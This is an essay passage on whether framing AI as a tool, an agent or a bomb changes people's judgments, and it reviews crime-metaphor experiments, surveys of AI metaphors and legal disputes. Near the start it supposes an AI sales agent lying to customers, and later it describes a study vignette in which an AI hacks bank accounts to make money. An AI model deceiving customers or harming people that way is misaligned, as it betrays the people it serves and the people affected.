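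A participant who sets the machine to maximise profit can easily foresee the false reports, even without choosing any of them. By the reasoning about the driver with epilepsy, that participant is to blame for the lies. Whoever designed the scale shares some responsibility, because a different design would have led to fewer lies. The same applies to a manager who tells an AI sales agent to maximise renewals and never asks what it says to customers. The agent's developer could require the manager to state whether the agent may exaggerate, which would make the dishonest choice as explicit as entering a 6 for a 1.

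## Whether the choice of analogy changes what people think

Köbis and colleagues found that people cheat more when they can give a machine a vague goal. Many writers on AI assume that descriptions influence people too, so that someone who hears AI called a tool will judge it differently from someone who hears it called an agent. The best-known experiments on how metaphors influence people are about crime.

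### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the students who had read about a beast favoured enforcement, such as hiring police or building jails, compared with 56% of those who had read about a virus. The rest favoured social reforms, such as better schools.

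In a second experiment, changing a single word was enough to change people's answers (71% against 54%). The word had no effect when people thought of a synonym for it and then read a report without the metaphor, so its associations alone don't explain the result. In two further experiments, people chose what to investigate to help the city. The metaphor affected their choice when it came in the first sentence of the report, but not when it came in the last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that people use a metaphor to organise what they read after it. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as an influence on their answer, and most pointed to the crime figures.

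Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, repeated the study with a neutral version that called crime a "problem". They also wrote a version of the report without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which might remind readers of a beast or a virus. The metaphor made no difference in any of their four experiments, which had 253 Dutch participants and then 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans. In two of the experiments, the researchers asked for people's views before the report as well as after it, and found that reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word the report used. By their calculation, the first three experiments were too small to detect a small effect, but the fourth was large enough.

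Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the disagreement came from one of the five policies offered, a neighbourhood watch with more community outreach. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people rated this policy 59 in 2011, but a new group rated it 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified it as reform and combined part of the data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with new data of their own. They also ran an experiment that offered only two policies, street patrols and education. The table shows the share of people who favoured enforcement.

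| Experiment | Participants | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2011, several metaphorical phrases** | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| **2011, one word changed** | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| **Steen and colleagues' largest experiment** | 697, without the neutral group | 53% | 55% |
| **Combined data, neighbourhood watch as enforcement** | 876 | 54% | 61% |
| **Combined data, neighbourhood watch as reform** | 876 | 34% | 30% |
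| **New experiment with two policies** | 521 | 61% | 53% |

The new ratings are a good reason to reclassify the policy, but an effect is weak evidence if its direction depends on how one answer is classified. A four-point gap between groups of this size would also arise by chance about one time in six, though it reached statistical significance in a model that adjusted for factors such as age, sex and political views.

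The experiment with two policies is more convincing, because people clearly see street patrols as enforcement and education as reform. The two metaphors produced a gap of about eight points, less than half the original one. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky wrote that a single metaphor could shift opinion by more than the difference between Democrats and Republicans. In this experiment the parties differed by 22 points, almost three times the gap between the metaphors.

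Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 studies of other political metaphors, with 34,783 participants, and concluded that metaphors shift beliefs and attitudes, though the effects are usually small and vary widely. The effects were larger when the metaphor shaped the ideas in a message than when it appeared only in the choice of words. For example, a news story can treat an election as a race by reporting who is ahead, without using a phrase such as "neck and neck". By the same reasoning, a speech that discusses AI in terms of treaties, inspectors and deterrence should affect listeners more than one that mentions a bomb in passing.

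But even an extended analogy may have little effect. *The Promise and Limitations of Using Analogies to Improve Decision-Relevant Understanding* tested a text that explained climate change by comparing it with a medical problem. Across two studies, the average effect on each belief was below 0.2 standard deviations and too small to distinguish from zero. An effect of 0.2 would move someone from the middle of the group to above 58% of it.

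### Calling AI a tool or an agent

After Christie's sold an AI-generated portrait for $432,000, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, studied how people divide the credit for such a work. People who saw the AI as more human-like divided credit and responsibility differently. Describing the AI as an agent or as a tool changed how human-like it seemed, and so changed who got the credit and responsibility. According to *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020), people gave the AI more responsibility for the painting when it was described as a human-like agent rather than a mere tool. Similarly, Jason Allen's claim to have made his prize-winning picture is easier to accept if Midjourney is a tool.

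A more recent experiment found little sign of such an effect. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had Americans read seven or eight pages of articles about AI and analysed the answers of the 815 who passed a reading test. Some read neutral articles that described AI in human-like terms, and others read the same articles without those terms. For example, the human-like version described recommendation systems as "smart engines" that make predictions about what people want to buy or watch. The other version described them as sets of algorithms that companies use to make predictions, which is close to a tool analogy because it names the companies as users.

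Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI does harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety tests work and whether AI is good for society. The wording made no substantial difference to their answers. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" with how well they fit an effect. Their result is therefore evidence that any immediate effect is small or absent, which is more informative than failing to find an effect. They also cite two earlier studies in which such language had no overall effect on judgments of AI products.

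Another 97 of the 815 participants read articles warning of catastrophe, and their views did change substantially. One article suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons, so the bomb analogy may have contributed. But the articles also described the dangers directly, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the analogy from the effect of those descriptions.

Hou and colleagues' result may be compatible with Epstein and colleagues' earlier one. Someone dividing the credit for a single painting may have little information besides the description, while most people already have opinions about AI in general. Hou and colleagues also measured responsibility by asking participants to rank the user, the developer and the AI, so a participant could blame the AI a little more without changing the ranking.

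People's judgments of an AI may depend more on what it does in a story than on what the story calls it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 participants read about an AI that hacked into bank accounts after a user asked it to make money. On average, they gave the AI a blame score of 78.4 and the user 45. A court would instead look for a person or company to hold responsible. Everyone read the same story, so the scores don't show how much the AI's autonomy contributed. But *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* covers research in which people assigned more responsibility and punishment to autonomous AI systems and robots than to supervised ones.

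### What Americans compare AI with

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the description. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues instead recruited 12,933 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 and asked each for the best metaphor for how AI works. They identified 20 common types from 11,790 usable answers.

The most common type, by a small margin, was a tool, such as a calculator, a hammer or a car engine, with 1,233 answers, or about 10%. A brain also made up about 10%, a search engine 9%, and an assistant and a robot 8% each. Only 57 people called AI a thief. None of the 20 types was a weapon or electricity. The question probably explains part of this, since people who compare AI with guns, bombs or electricity are usually talking about its effects on society, not how it works.

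Cheng and colleagues measured how human-like each metaphor was by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would be more likely than "it" in the same sentence. "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so comparing AI to a teacher counts as human-like. By this measure, human-likeness rose by 34% over the period. They estimated warmth from how close each metaphor was in meaning to words for friendliness and kindness, and it rose by 41%. People compared AI more often to teachers, friends and assistants, and less often to computers and search engines. The share who called AI a tool showed no significant trend. These results describe how people talk about AI, and someone who calls it an assistant may still believe that a human makes every decision.

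The survey also asked how much people trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. Cheng and colleagues' full model had an r² of 0.21 for trust and 0.18 for willingness to use AI, where r² is the share of the variation in people's answers that a model accounts for, from 0 to 1. The date of the survey and participants' age, gender, ethnicity and existing use of AI accounted for more than half of this on their own (0.12 and 0.10). The type of metaphor added only 0.03 and 0.02, and the metaphor's human-likeness, warmth and competence added about 0.06 and 0.05.

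These figures show only an association. Calling AI a friend might lead someone to trust it, but someone who already trusts AI is also more likely to call it a friend. A good experience with a chatbot could produce both the trust and the metaphor. Everyone gave a metaphor before answering the questions about trust, which may also have strengthened the link. The researchers did not follow the same people from month to month, so they can't tell whether anyone's trust changed after their metaphor did.

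Cheng and colleagues worry that warm metaphors encourage too much trust, and suggest that "tool" may be more accurate than "genie" or "god". That was reasonable advice about the chatbots of 2024, but it suits AI agents that choose their own steps less well. Only an experiment could show whether changing the metaphor would change how much people trust AI.

### What an analogy can establish about AI

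A persuasive analogy may still be a poor guide to AI. One objection is that most analogies about AI risk provide almost no evidence about how real systems behave, but leave people thinking they understand those systems. For example, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra has mentioned a comparison between training AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be cute when young but could tear off its owner's face as an adult. A golden retriever is much less dangerous to raise. The chimpanzee example shows that a friendly upbringing can fail, but it isn't evidence that AI is more like a chimpanzee than a dog.

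According to this objection, an analogy can help explain an idea or give someone a mental picture, but neither is evidence. An analogy becomes evidence only when people use it as one case in a larger set to estimate how often something happens. They have to look for all the relevant cases, including those that don't suit their argument.

The objection applies equally to tool analogies. The claim that tools have never got out of control is about frequency, so it depends on what counts as a tool. The record is excellent if it covers only toasters and can openers, but much worse if it includes guard dogs and mercenaries, which also serve as tools. Electricity is better evidence, because economic historians have measured how long factories took to gain from it and can compare it with computers, but it is evidence only about the significance of AI. Pencils, guns, electric currents and bombs don't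 make choices, so experience with them can't show how a system that does will behave.

In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that modern AI is a fundamentally new kind of thing, which no single metaphor can capture. One of his examples is the "stochastic parrot", a critical name for a language model that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Barak compares two versions of GPT-3, an early language model. The larger version was only slightly better at guessing the next token, with a probability of roughly 17.7% instead of 14%, but it scored 94% on subtracting three-digit numbers, compared with 9% for the smaller one. The metaphor describes what the models were trained to do, but gives no reason to expect such a large improvement in subtraction.

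Barak also points out that "computer" once meant a person who did calculations for a living. The machines replaced these people, but that was a tiny part of the machines' effect on work. Someone who tried to predict that effect from the name would have foreseen the loss of this one job but missed nearly all the other changes.

Even so, Barak uses metaphors in his own teaching and research. He recommends limited claims of the form "this aspect of AI is like X", which leave room for other comparisons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some autonomy, while its objectives and conditions of use still depend on people.

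An analogy can also suggest a hypothesis to test. Barak argued that human learning is a better model for modern AI than statistical learning is. If the resemblance were close enough, AI should benefit greatly from a curriculum, as schoolchildren do. As of 2023, he had not seen a convincing demonstration of this. The analogy was still useful because it gave researchers something to check, as Franklin's comparison of lightning with laboratory electricity did.

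Some defenders of analogies say that nobody can avoid them, because people can't observe AI systems that don't exist yet, and even a forecast that extends current trends assumes that the future will resemble the past. This is a good argument about future systems. Analogies are less necessary for present ones, because researchers can read the records of what AI agents did and rerun an incident with altered evidence.

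Courts have less choice, because they must decide which existing law covers a new technology. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, a summary of Maas's work, gives two American examples. In copyright suits against the makers of image generators, the parties dispute whether the software is a "collage tool" that copies human works or an "art inspector" that analyses them. The other is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for illegal content that comes entirely from other people. It would probably protect a chatbot's maker if courts treated the chatbot like a search engine, but not if they treated the chatbot as a creator of content.

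One court ruling can affect a whole industry, so the choice of analogy could matter far more in court than the eight-point gap in the crime experiment suggests. But judges hear both analogies and arguments against each, while participants in the crime experiments read only one.

### Who benefits from each analogy

*Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) treats metaphors in AI policy as strategic choices that can reveal a speaker's goals. For example, describing AI development as a race emphasises speed over safety, which suits people who want fewer rules.

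Each of the four tool analogies serves someone's interests. A company that sells writing software gains if customers think of the software as a pencil, which needs no licence. The gun analogy suits developers who want users to take the blame for misuse. Comparing AI with electricity helps companies that want public support for data centres, and lets them tell investors that large gains can take decades. The nuclear bomb analogy suits those who want government money or controls on a rival's chips. Both sides of the dispute between Amodei and Huang had money at stake. Calling AI an agent can be just as useful, as when Air Canada tried to avoid liability for what its chatbot had said.

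According to The Regulatory Review, Maas argues that the American military's early use of "cyberspace" made the internet sound like another place to fight, alongside land, sea, air and space, and that this helped to justify creating US Cyber Command. But the military may have adopted the word because it already wanted a role there, in which case the word had less influence than Maas suggests.

An analogy can be sound even if the speaker benefits from people accepting it. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from the claim that house fires are dangerous, and the claim is true. The speaker's interest is still a reason to check the argument more carefully, especially for differences between the two things compared that the speaker has left out.

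It is also hard to predict from people's interests which analogy they will prefer. An AI company may prefer to compare AI to a pencil when seeking customers and to a bomb when seeking a defence contract. Critics of AI companies have interests too. An artist who sues the maker of an image generator, for example, benefits if the court sees the generator as a collage tool. If having an interest in an analogy were enough to refute it, the court could dismiss both the collage tool and art inspector analogies without asking how the software works.
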